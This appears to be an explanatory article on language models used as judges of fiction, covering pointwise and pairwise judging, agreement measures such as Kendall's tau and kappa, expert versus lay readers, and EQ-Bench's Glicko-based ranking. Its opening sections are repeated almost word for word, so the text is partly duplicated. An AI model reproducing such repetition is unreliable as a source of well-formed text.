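# Language models as judges of long fiction and their biases

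## How a language model judges a story

A language model judge is a language model that reads a text and returns a score, a preference or a ranking. Most judges of fiction are prompted judges, general-purpose chat models that work from instructions alone. Others are trained judges, also called reward models, which researchers have fine-tuned on human preferences or ratings.

Judges rank models on creative-writing leaderboards. They also supply the reward when developers train a story-writing model by reinforcement learning, as in *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), where a model learned to retell short stories. Both uses need many verdicts, and human readers are slow and expensive. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, call it impractical to scale human annotation to stories of more than 100,000 tokens. (A token is the unit of text a model processes, about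 three-quarters of an English word.) The 600 novels in their study average 121,000 tokens, or roughly 90,000 words, which take six hours to read at 250 words a minute.

The stories used in this research vary widely in length. Those in *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) come from a Reddit forum for writing prompts and average 550 words. The creative-writing texts in LongJudgeBench, the test set introduced in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), average about 3,500 tokens, the length of a short chapter. The novels in Yang and Jin's collection are on average about 165 times as long as the Reddit stories, and the longest has 397,000 tokens. Most of what researchers know about judges comes from short texts. In the earlier story datasets that Yang and Jin list, average length ranges from 79 to 2,500 tokens.

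### What the judge receives and returns

Chen and colleagues divide a judging task into an instruction, the content and a response. The instruction contains the original writing task, the required form of verdict and any aids the designer adds, such as a reference text or a rubric (a written list of criteria that the judge scores one by one). The content is the story or stories to be judged. For a novel, it may be one chapter at a time or a summary of the book. The response is the verdict, often preceded by an explanation.

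Suppose a language model is given this prompt: "You are judging short fiction. The writer's task was a story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter meant for someone else. The story follows. Rate it from 1 to 10 on plot, characters and prose. Give one sentence of reasons for each, then end with a line containing only the three numbers." The model might reply: "Plot: the sender's identity is obvious by the second paragraph, so the ending falls flat. Characters: the keeper's reluctance to open the letter is convincing. Prose: clean, though heavy on sea imagery. 5, 8, 7." A short program then extracts the last line and stores the three numbers or their mean, 6.7.

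*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar template for rating chat answers, which also puts the reasoning before the score. The reasoning goes first because a language model produces text from left to right, so reasons can affect the score only if they come before it.

How much the prompt's wording matters is less clear. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) tried four prompts on small models of the time. The plainest asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Asking for an explanation had little effect on agreement with human raters, and adding detailed guidelines for each point on the scale tended to lower it. Giving the judge a human-written story on the same writing prompt for reference had mixed results. When people checked 100 of the explanations, they found that 31% contained claims the story did not support. The prompt with guidelines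 also asked for an explanation, but 40% of the ratings it produced came without one. Larger current models may well do better, but a fluent explanation is still poor evidence of how the model arrived at its score.

### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging

The lighthouse example is pointwise judging, in which the judge scores one story at a time. Each new story takes only one call to the model. But the judge has no other story to compare it with, and on a five-point or ten-point scale many stories get the same score.

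In pairwise judging, the judge reads two texts and picks the better one. Fein and colleagues had their prompted judges give an explanation and then answer "A" or "B". They ran every pair in both orders because a story's position can influence the verdict. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, and a hundred stories make 4,950 pairs. *Knockout LLM Assessment* discusses sorting methods that avoid most of these comparisons, but with these methods some texts are never compared directly.

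## How a language model judges a story

A language model judge is a language model that reads a text and returns a score, a preference or a ranking. Most judges of fiction are prompted judges, which are general-purpose chat models that work from instructions alone. Others are trained judges, also called reward models, which researchers have fine-tuned on human preferences or ratings.

Judges rank models on creative-writing leaderboards. They also supply the reward when developers train a story-writing model by reinforcement learning, as in *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), where a model learned to retell short stories. Both uses require many verdicts, and human readers are slow and expensive. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) say that scaling human annotation to stories of more than 100,000 tokens is impractical. (A token is the unit of text a model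 processes, about three-quarters of an English word.) The 600 novels they use average 121,000 tokens, or roughly 90,000 words, which would take six hours each to read at 250 words a minute.

Studies of language models as judges use stories of very different lengths. In *LitBench* (2025), Fein, Russo and colleagues collected stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts, and these average 550 words. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), by Chen, Dong and colleagues, introduced a test set called LongJudgeBench, whose creative-writing texts average about 3,500 tokens, the length of a short chapter. The average novel in Yang and Jin's collection is about 165 times as long as the average Reddit story, and their longest has 397,000 tokens. Most of what researchers know about these judges comes from short texts. In the earlier story datasets that Yang and Jin list,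 average lengths range from 79 to 2,500 tokens.

### What the judge receives and returns

Chen and colleagues divide a judging task into an instruction, a content and a response. The instruction contains the original writing task, the form of verdict required and any aids the designer adds, such as a reference text or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria that the judge scores one by one. The content is the story or stories to be judged. For a novel, the judge may receive one chapter at a time, or a summary instead of the book. The response is the verdict, often preceded by an explanation.

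In an invented example, the prompt reads: "You are judging short fiction. The writer was asked for a story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter meant for someone else. The story follows. Rate it from 1 to 10 on plot, characters and prose. Give one sentence of reasons for each, then end with a line containing only the three numbers." After the story, the judge might return: "Plot: the sender's identity is obvious by the second paragraph, so the ending falls flat. Characters: the keeper's reluctance to open the letter is convincing. Prose: clean, though heavy on sea imagery. 5, 8, 7." A short program then reads the last line and stores the three numbers, or their mean of 6.7.

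*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar template for rating chat answers, which also puts the reasoning before the score. This order lets the reasoning affect the score, because a language model produces text from left to right.

How much the wording of the prompt matters is less clear. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) tried four prompts on small models of the time. The simplest asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Asking for an explanation had little effect on agreement with human raters, and adding detailed guidelines for each point on the scale tended to lower it. Providing a human-written story on the same writing prompt for reference gave mixed results. When people checked 100 of the models' explanations, they found that 31% contained claims that the story didn't support. Under the prompt with guidelines, 40% of ratings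 came without an explanation, although the prompt asked for one. Larger current models may well do better, but a fluent explanation is still poor evidence of how the model reached its score.

### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging

The lighthouse example is pointwise judging, in which the judge scores one text on its own. Each new story takes only one call to the model. But the judge has no other story to compare it with, and on a five-point or ten-point scale many stories get the same score.

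In pairwise judging, the judge sees two texts and picks the better one. Fein and colleagues had their prompted judges explain their reasoning and then answer "A" or "B". They ran each pair in both orders because a story's position can influence the verdict. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, and a hundred stories already make 4,950 pairs. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) describes running a sorting algorithm on the verdicts to skip most of the pairs.

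Listwise judging gives the judge several texts at once and asks it to rank them. LongJudgeBench uses it for scientific surveys. With novels, input length is a problem for both comparative formats. Two average novels come to 242,000 tokens before the instructions, and five come to more than 600,000.

Scores turn into preferences easily, since the text with the higher score wins. Going the other way, from a pile of pairwise verdicts to one score per text, takes a model of how strength produces wins. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952. It gives each text a strength r and sets the chance that A beats B at

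P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A's strength is 1 higher than B's, A should win 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every strength doesn't change the predicted win rates. To fit the model, a program searches for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable.

The formula assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, A must beat C 88% of the time. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths can reproduce those preferences, and the fitted strengths will hide the cycle. Such cycles can be expected in fiction, where one reader cares about plot and another about prose style.

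Leaderboard ratings and many trained judges use this formula or a close variant. Fein and colleagues trained some of their judges by having the model score each story in a pair separately, then adjusting the model to widen the gap in favour of the story that readers preferred. Once trained, a judge of this type scores one text at a time.

### Measuring agreement with readers

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the text that ranks higher under the human standard. For example, if human readers rank four novels P, Q, R, S from best to worst and a judge ranks them Q, P, S, R, the judge reverses two of the six pairs (P and Q, and R and S) and orders the other four as the readers do. Its pair accuracy is 4/6, or 67%. Guessing gives 50% on average.

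Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. If the rankings agree on four of six pairs, tau is 4/6 − 2/6 = 0.33. Tau runs from −1, for a complete reversal, to 1, for identical order. Without ties, pairwise accuracy equals (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.33 and an accuracy of 67% describe the same result, although the first can look like failure and the second like modest success.

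The conversion formula doesn't hold when there are ties. If the judge had scored the novels 8, 8, 7 and 6, it would have ordered five pairs correctly and left one tied. Chen and colleagues count a tie as correct only where the human standard also has a tie, so accuracy would be 5/6, or 83%. The common variant tau-b, which adjusts the denominator for ties, would be 0.91, which the formula would convert to 96%. Coarse pointwise scales produce many ties, so how a study handles them can change its main result.

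Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If judge and reader agree on 70% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Chance agreement depends on how often each side gives each answer. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the majority of three judges matched the majority of human experts 69.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.30, which implies chance agreement of about 56%.

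### Single stories and whole systems

A judge may rank writing models much as readers do and still disagree with those readers about a large share of the stories. Story-level agreement compares the judge's score for each story with the readers' score. System-level agreement averages each writing model's scores over all its stories, then compares the judge's ranking of the models with the readers' ranking.

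Averaging scores over many stories reduces a judge's random error. Suppose a judge's score typically misses the readers' score by one point on a five-point scale, up or down at random. For a single story, an error that large hides most real differences in quality. Over 100 stories by the same model, the error in the average falls to about a tenth of a point, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of stories.

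Chhun and colleagues measured agreement with human ratings at both levels, rankings of systems and single stories. They used 1,056 short stories, written by people and by older generators such as GPT-2, which humans had rated on six criteria: relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. The judges were GPT-3.5 and three open models of 7 or 13 billion parameters, all now obsolete. The best of them, Beluga-13B, reached a tau of 0.70 with the human ranking of systems. Individual human raters averaged 0.73, which is slightly inflated because each rater's own scores were part of the average used as the standard. On single stories, Beluga-13B's tau was 0.25. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.70 means ordering 85% of pairs correctly, and 0.25 means about 62%.

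Beluga-13B gave nearly the same scores when the researchers repeated the ratings, so randomness in the judge does not explain the weak story-level result. The model was far more consistent with itself than the human raters were with one another, and it disagreed with them in a stable way. Some of the disagreement must also come from noise in the human ratings, which no judge can predict.

The system-level result also calls for some caution. It comes from only a handful of systems, and the statistical tests did not clearly separate the judge's 0.70 from the 0.57 of BARTScore, an older automatic measure. The systems were also probably easy to rank. Beluga-13B's average ratings ranged from 1.5 for the story generator HINT to 3.4 for the human writers, and a judge can rank systems that far apart without detecting subtle differences. Current models differ far less in quality than HINT and a human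 writer do.

Similar patterns appear outside fiction. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and language-model judge ratings of how chat models behave. For single responses, the correlations ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Ratings averaged per model agreed much better, though agreement on deference remained poor.

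But averaging removes only random error. A judge that consistently favors one system's style will still favor it at the hundredth verdict. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent judges decide 4,000 comparisons between chat answers, each with a human vote. The judges' median kappa was 0.22. Leaving out human ties lowered this figure, because every tie from a judge then counted as a disagreement. Two judges came close to the human ranking of the nine systems, with a tau of 0.89, or two of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order. Another, GPT-6 Luna, had a tau of 0.17, with fifteen pairs in the wrong order. On 16 of the 23 pairs where the human preference was reasonably large, Luna's verdicts did not settle on the human side at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair. The details may not carry over from chat answers to fiction, but the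 result shows that strong agreement with human rankings of systems can't be assumed of every capable model.

It is still unclear how well newer models judge individual stories. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Gemini-3-Flash reached an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of three human raters over 200 stories, while an average human rater reached 0.40 with the median of the other two. This comparison slightly favours the model because a median of three ratings is a steadier target than a median of two. Both figures are Spearman's rho, which is usually higher than tau on the same data. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a tau-b above 0.30 on only one of eleven subjective qualities, and 0.01 for surprise.

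In *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, a survey of 68 papers, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) repeat the contrast that Chhun and colleagues drew. Across the wider literature, they find low to moderate agreement between model judges and people, with large differences between criteria. On a scale of psychological depth, the correlation averaged 0.51 and rose to 0.68 for empathy. On a set of creativity tests, three models from 2023 had correlations near zero with expert writers. But the experts agreed only moderately with one another on those tests, with a kappa (in a version for more than two raters) of 0.41, which fell as low as 0.27 on individual tests. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reliability of any evaluator of creative writing, human or machine, depends on a consensus that does not always exist.

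## Whose judgement the judge should match

Readers disagree about stories, so a judge can match one group of readers well and another badly, and its builders have to decide whose verdicts it should reproduce. The usual choices are online crowds who vote on stories, readers who rate books they chose to read, paid annotators, and professional writers and editors.

### What each standard measures and costs

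Crowd votes are plentiful and almost free. They include Reddit upvotes and votes on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two chatbot answers and choose the better one. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, says that LMArena's users often spend only a few seconds on a comparison, which favours confident prose and polished formatting over coherence. As an example of a slip that casual voters miss, it describes a story in which a character sits in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. Surge has a commercial reason to criticise free votes, but readers can catch such a slip only if they read both passages, which may be 200 pages apart in a novel.

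Ratings on book sites such as Goodreads mostly come from people who have read the whole book. But they chose it, usually because they expected to like it, and they knew who wrote it.

Paid annotators can read texts they didn't choose, with the author's name hidden, but they may not read carefully. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) cites two reasons for avoiding crowd workers. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk struggled to tell model-written stories from human ones, while English teachers did not. Also, by one estimate, 33 to 46% of crowd workers used language models to do their tasks, and a judge that matches those workers' answers is partly matching another language model.

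Professional writers, editors and teachers of writing are used to reading closely and can explain their verdicts. But they are expensive, and a small panel of them may have had similar training.

For a novel, most of the cost is reading time. The average novel in Yang and Jin's collection takes about six hours to read. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, paid general readers about $15 an hour. At that rate, reading a novel would cost $90. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* received $80 for two to two and a half hours, so six hours of their reading would cost $190 to $240. Judging a story of 1,500 to 2,500 words on a full set of questions, with written reasons, cost $20 and took half an hour. At the same rate per word, judging a novel would cost $720 to $1,200 and take 18 to 30 hours. Having three experts read each of Yang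 and Jin's 600 novels, without judging them, would cost roughly $350,000 to $430,000.

These prices explain why most expert evidence comes from very short texts.

### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

The creativity tests on which 2023 models scored near zero are the Torrance Test of Creative Writing (TTCW). Chakrabarty, Laban and their co-authors adapted it from psychological tests of how people think, which E. Paul Torrance published in 1966, to measure the finished story instead.

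To write the questions, the researchers asked eight writers and teachers of writing what they look for under Torrance's four headings: fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. They merged the 126 suggestions into 14 yes/no tests, such as whether the ending feels earned, whether the story avoids clichés and whether it has a subtext. A story's score is the number of tests it passes.

The researchers then collected twelve stories from *The New Yorker*, between 1,000 and 2,400 words long. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 a one-sentence summary of each plot, and had each model write a story from it and expand that story to about the length of the original. Ten new experts, among them university teachers of writing and literary agents, judged the 48 stories without knowing who had written them. Three experts read each story, giving 2,016 yes/no answers with reasons in total. *The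 New Yorker*'s stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%.

On single tests, the experts agreed only moderately, with the average kappa of 0.41 given earlier. They agreed much more on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69. Part of that agreement on totals probably comes from the choice of stories. The professional stories passed about twelve tests each and the models' stories between one and four, so experts could produce similar totals just by recognising professional work. The same effect appears on single tests, where agreement was highest, at 0.66, on subtext and on originality of theme. On those tests, the professional stories passed at least 75% of the time and no model passed more than 20%. The experts might have agreed less if all the stories had been of similar quality.

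The researchers also used the three models as judges, with prompts that asked them to list relevant passages before answering yes or no. Average kappa with the majority of the three experts was 0.035 for GPT-4, 0.016 for GPT-3.5 and −0.006 for Claude. The difference in quality was clear to the experts, who put *The New Yorker*'s story first 89% of the time when they ranked the four stories on each plot.

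### Newer judges against expert readers

In *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested later models as judges of the same stories. They measured whether each judge ranked the three model-written stories on each plot in the same order as the experts. With the original prompts, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o both reached a pair accuracy of 64%, no better than Claude 1.3. The researchers then gave the judges the *New Yorker* story as a reference and asked whether each model-written story was better or worse than it on each test. Accuracy rose to 75% for Claude 3.5 and 72% for GPT-4o.

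The gain is uncertain because twelve plots with three stories each make only 36 pairs. An agreement rate of 64% is 23 correct pairs and 75% is 27, and the margin of error around 75% is about 14 points either way. Li and colleagues also chose the pass mark that best matched the experts, and they don't describe checking it on a separate set of stories. The result also depended on the answer scale. For Qwen2-72B, an open model, the rank correlation with experts was 0.22 on a five-point scale, −0.07 on a three-point scale and 0.01 on a seven-point scale. The method also requires a good reference story on the same plot. A model can write the reference, as GPT-4 did for a second dataset, but for a new novel someone would have to produce one.

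In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) had three open models apply the 14 tests to 263,911 stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words, scoring each test from 1 to 10 instead of yes or no. They dropped one model, which gave a 10 in 93% of cases. The other two agreed weakly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.206, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers say the resulting labels should not be treated as human-verified. The dataset is far larger than the original 48 stories, but it can't be used to establish whether newer judges agree with experts on longer stories.

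Other researchers have used experts but not the TTCW. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) treats edits to a text as evidence of what people prefer. It reports that reward models trained on such edits reached 74% accuracy on a writing-quality benchmark, and it checks the models in a study with nine professional writers.

Surge collected more than 5,000 blind comparisons from professional screenwriters, poets, copyeditors and other experienced writers, on tasks from short stories to everyday emails. It claims that EQ-Bench, a leaderboard whose creative-writing scores came from a Claude 3.7 judge, agreed with expert writers "as little as 43%" of the time. That would be worse than guessing if the judge was choosing between two texts. But "as little as" suggests that 43% is the lowest of several figures, and Surge was promoting a rival leaderboard. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing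 how often Surge's experts agreed with one another.

### Where expert and lay readers diverge

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* provides the clearest comparison of expert and lay readers. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. These writers and three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose the better-written excerpt from pairs of one human and one AI text, without knowing which was which. In another part of the experiment, the AI text came from versions of GPT-4o, each fine-tuned on one author's complete works.

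| AI text | Readers | Chose the AI excerpt | Agreement within the group (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | MFA-trained | about 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted models | General | about 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | MFA-trained | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | General | 70% | 0.12 |

The first two percentages are calculated from the study's odds ratios, which look more dramatic: 0.13 for MFA-trained readers and 1.82 for general readers. The study divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two excerpts to choose from, the odds of choosing one are the inverse of the odds of choosing the other, so the study's ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. A ratio of 0.13 therefore means that MFA-trained readers chose the AI excerpt a little over a quarter of the time.

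With prompted models, general readers preferred the AI text and MFA-trained readers preferred the human text, so a judge that matched one group would have disagreed with the other. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text, though general readers did so by a larger margin. The researchers attribute part of the change to style. MFA-trained readers liked prompted excerpts less when an AI detector recognised them more easily, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of that effect. General readers did not penalise detectable text.

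The MFA-trained readers had also written the human excerpts. None judged their own, but they were comparing machine text with the work of their peers. The general readers agreed with each other barely more than they would have by chance, even though the group's preference for AI text was statistically clear. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon also cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times* in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

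### The human ceiling

When readers disagree, no judge can agree with all of them. Researchers therefore compare a judge's accuracy with the human ceiling, which is how often readers agree with each other, though a judge can exceed it.

Suppose that each pair of stories has a majority favourite, and that every reader independently picks it with probability 0.85. Two readers agree if both pick the favourite or both pick the other story:

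0.85² + 0.15² = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745

The human ceiling, which is how often two readers agree with each other, is 74.5%. A judge that always picks the story most readers prefer agrees with a single reader 85% of the time. It exceeds the ceiling because its choices don't vary with individual taste, as both readers' choices do. The same judge would agree with the majority vote of three readers 94% of the time, because the vote cancels out some of the differences in their tastes.

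The calculation also works backwards. If two readers agree on a share A of pairs, a judge with exactly the majority taste matches a single reader this often:

(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that can be used in the formula. Three professional annotators with creative writing experience compared 500 pairs of stories, each with one story from a small Qwen model and one from the same model after further training. Any two annotators agreed on between 76.8% and 84.8% of the pairs, a little above the 74.5% in the example, and all three agreed on 70.8%. When three people choose between two stories and aren't unanimous, exactly one of the three possible pairings of people agrees. Average agreement between two annotators was therefore 70.8% plus a third of the remaining 29.2%, or 80.5%. Putting 0.805 into the formula gives 89%.

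That figure is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that readers are equally divided on every pair. Suppose instead that readers are unanimous on 49% of pairs and split evenly on the other 51%. Two readers still agree 74.5% of the time (0.49 + 0.51/2). An ideal judge can match a given reader on only half of the evenly split pairs, so it also scores 74.5%. The best possible score against one of Motwani's annotators is therefore between 80.5% and 89%, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs.

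A judge's accuracy should also be compared with a baseline, and 50% can be too low. Motwani and colleagues report that their annotators preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, so a program that always chose that model's story, without reading either one, would have agreed with them equally often. A judge with 75% accuracy on these pairs would do only slightly better, and would have learned little about individual stories.

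The general readers in the MFA study had a kappa of 0.08 on prompted text, which means that two readers agreed on roughly 55% of pairs. By the formula, a judge with the majority taste would then agree with a single reader on at most 66% of pairs. A developer who saw 66% might conclude that the judge was poor and keep changing it, though no judge could do better against single readers from this group.

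Agreement is much higher when the task is to describe a story. In Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, people who labelled stories by genre, style and tone agreed with each other 91.63% of the time, and a language model agreed with people 89.86% of the time. Chance agreement is also lower with nine genres to choose from than with two stories. A judge that labels stories this well may still be poor at deciding which story is better.

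### Whether fiction has a quality to match

The ceiling calculation treats a reader's departure from the majority as error. Researchers disagree about whether that is right.

The psychologist Teresa Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique rests on the idea that the most valid measure of a work's creativity is the collective judgement of experts in its field. The experts receive no list of criteria, so if they reach similar verdicts, the argument goes, they must be responding to something in the work. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) calls the technique reliable but labour-intensive. The MFA-trained readers fit this view. They were asked only which excerpt was better written, with no rubric for writing quality, and their kappa was 0.41 on prompted text and 0.67 on fine-tuned text.

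Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, take the opposite view, that differences between readers are meaningful and that a single average hides them. In earlier studies, ordinary readers often preferred AI text, while literary experts preferred professional writers. To explain this conflict, they combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a small model that used 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone, to predict which of two texts that person would prefer. They then grouped readers by which features mattered most. One group, mostly lay readers, responded to readability and richness of language, while the other, mostly experts, responded to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and the movement of emotion through the story.

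Some of the difference between the groups may come from what they read and what the researchers asked them, because each dataset used one kind of reader, with its own texts and questions. The business students rated film synopses for qualities such as readability and attractiveness, while the experts in the TTCW dataset answered the 14 tests about short stories.

The MFA study doesn't have this problem, because both groups compared the same pairs. If lay readers were just less accurate than experts, they should have leaned the same way, but less strongly. When the comparison involved prompted models, they leaned the other way, and adding more lay readers would only have made that opposite preference more certain. This is good evidence that the two groups' tastes differ, at least on 450-word excerpts. Someone who believes both groups value the same qualities could reply that polished prose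 impresses people in a short excerpt but becomes tiresome over a whole book, so the groups might agree about a whole novel. The experiment can't test this because it used only short excerpts.

Agreement among experts may also reflect a shared education. All 28 MFA-trained readers lived in the United States and came from well-known programmes there. *Art or Artifice?* similarly says that its own tests may carry the Western bias of a panel with a background in literary fiction. A story told from a single point of view may lose marks on the test for diverse perspectives, and one that follows a traditional mythic structure may lose them for formal originality. A detective novel or a romance could be marked down in the same way, since its readers expect a familiar form. *CLIN* (2026), a framework for judging short Persian literary texts, cites research in which models agreed with people more consistently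 overall but had trouble with judgements that depend on culture or context.

Some proposals fall between these positions. Marco and colleagues cite Bizzoni and colleagues, who argue for averaging ratings only within a coherent group of readers, because judgements inside such a group are consistent. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), an evaluation protocol for very short Spanish fiction, recommends using both experts and general readers, since general readers tend to value readability, entertainment and emotional impact over formal complexity. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) has professionals compare outputs in pairs and rate them on three scales, which range from qualities on which professionals should agree to those on which they can be expected to differ. A model should be right on the former and adapt to what the user wants on the latter. *Curiosity-Driven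 LLM-as-a-judge* goes furthest by modelling the judgements of individual experts.

For most judges of fiction, the practical choice is which group of readers to match. A publisher of popular novels and the editor of a literary magazine need different standards, and pooling their readers may satisfy neither. If a benchmark gave equal weight to the MFA-trained and general readers of prompted text, the combined preference for the AI excerpt would be 42%. A judge trained to match that figure would learn a mild preference for human writing, which is too weak to match the experts and the opposite of the general readers' preference.

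## Turning judgements into a ranking

A leaderboard reduces thousands of judgements to one number per model. Its designer decides what to ask the judge, which texts to compare and how to combine the judgements, and each decision can change the ranking.

### EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3

Samuel Paech runs EQ-Bench, a group of leaderboards. One of them, Creative Writing v3, ranks models on short pieces of English fiction. *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide that quotes the benchmark's documentation, explains that version 2 had saturated, meaning that the judge could no longer tell the strongest models apart. For version 3, Paech chose prompts that bring out weaknesses, requiring humour, romance, a clear sense of physical space or an unusual first-person narrator.

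A full evaluation has five steps:

1. The model answers 32 prompts three times each, which makes 96 texts. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, is 0.7. A second setting, min_p, is 0.1, so the model never picks a token less than a tenth as likely as the likeliest one.
2. The judge scores each text by itself against a rubric.
3. These scores give the model a provisional rating, which places it among the models already on the board.
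4. The judge compares the model's texts with those of its neighbours on the board. On each of nine criteria, it names a winner and marks the margin with one to five plus signs.
5. A program updates the ratings, and the matches continue until the ratings settle.

The nine criteria cover character, originality, writing quality, coherence, adherence to the prompt, and world and atmosphere, plus the avoidance of clichés, flowery verbosity and gratuitous metaphor.

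Comparing models that are close in rank saves money because a match between a very strong and a very weak model has a predictable result. According to the guide, a full evaluation costs about $10, half of what researchers paid an expert to assess one short story.

Published descriptions differ on which model is the judge. The guide names Claude Sonnet 4, while Surge AI and Codesota's benchmark-directory page, *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3*, name the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Changing the judge can change the models' ranking, as Han and Kim found with chat answers. A quoted EQ-Bench score should therefore include the judge's name and a date.

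According to the guide, the benchmark has controls for four biases. It cuts outputs to 4,000 characters to limit length bias, takes steps against position bias, and penalises showy vocabulary and muddled poetic prose. Since 4,000 characters is roughly 700 words, the cut may remove a story's ending.

The ranking does not control for other biases. The judge is a Claude model and may prefer its own writing, which could help other Claude models. It may also favour cheerful or dark stories, or the stock phrases that language models overuse. It marks down models that tend towards erotica. The leaderboard shows separate figures for repetition, overused phrases and the share of words with three or more syllables, so readers can at least see when a highly rated model has one of these habits.

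### How a match changes a rating

Surge AI published a verdict by EQ-Bench's judge on a pair of stories. The prompt asked for a short story about moving from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Story A won seven criteria with 28 plus signs in total. Story B won the two criteria on verbosity and poetic overload, with three plus signs.

The effect of such a verdict is easiest to see in Elo, the older rating system from chess. Elo predicts A's result from the difference between the two ratings:

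E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(RA − RB)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where 174 points equal one unit of strength. After the match, A's rating moves towards the actual result S:

new RA = RA + K(S − E)

K sets how far ratings move after each comparison. Suppose the model behind A has a rating of 1400, the model behind B has 1500 and K is 32. A's expected result is 0.36. In ordinary Elo a win counts as 1, so A's model would gain 20 points. A simplified system could account for the margin by setting S to A's share of the plus signs, which is 28/31, or 0.90. A's model would then gain 17 points and B's would lose 17. If A had won by 17 plus signs to 14, S would be 0.55 and A's model would gain only 6 points.

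EQ-Bench uses Glicko-2, a successor to Elo by the statistician Mark Glickman, and modifies it to account for margins of victory. The Glicko systems store an uncertainty with each rating, called the rating deviation, and use it in place of a fixed K. Under the original Glicko formula, a newcomer with a deviation of 200 gains 86 points for beating an equally rated opponent whose rating is almost certain, while an established model with a deviation of 50 gains 7. The win also reduces the newcomer's deviation to 173. Glicko-2 also tracks how erratic a player's results are.

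This places a new model quickly without disturbing the other models' ratings. But Glickman designed the system for players whose strength changes over time, and a model's 96 texts stay the same. Updating after each match also makes the ratings depend on the order of the matches, which is one reason to continue until they settle. A Bradley-Terry fit avoids this problem by using all the verdicts at once, and EQ-Bench uses one on its separate leaderboard for emotional intelligence.

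The choice of rating system can matter a great deal when there are few verdicts. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive machine writing, cites an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues of 115 people who voted on a chatbot comparison site. Bradley-Terry rankings based on each person's votes had a mean correlation of only 0.04 with the ranking from all votes combined, compared with 0.43 for Elo rankings. One possible reason is that a model that wins all its matches has no finite Bradley-Terry strength, since a higher strength always fits the results better. Elo changes a rating by a limited amount after each match, so a handful of votes can't produce an extreme rating.

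EQ-Bench also rescales its ratings so that DeepSeek-R1 always has 1500 and a small model, ministral-3b, always has 200. This prevents each new entrant from shifting the whole table, but it changes what a difference in points means. If the two anchor models were really 650 Elo points apart, the published scale would double every gap, and a 400-point lead would correspond to winning 76% of matches instead of the 91% it means in ordinary Elo. Anyone who runs the benchmark independently also needs Paech's file of past results, because ratings are only meaningful relative to the other models in the pool.

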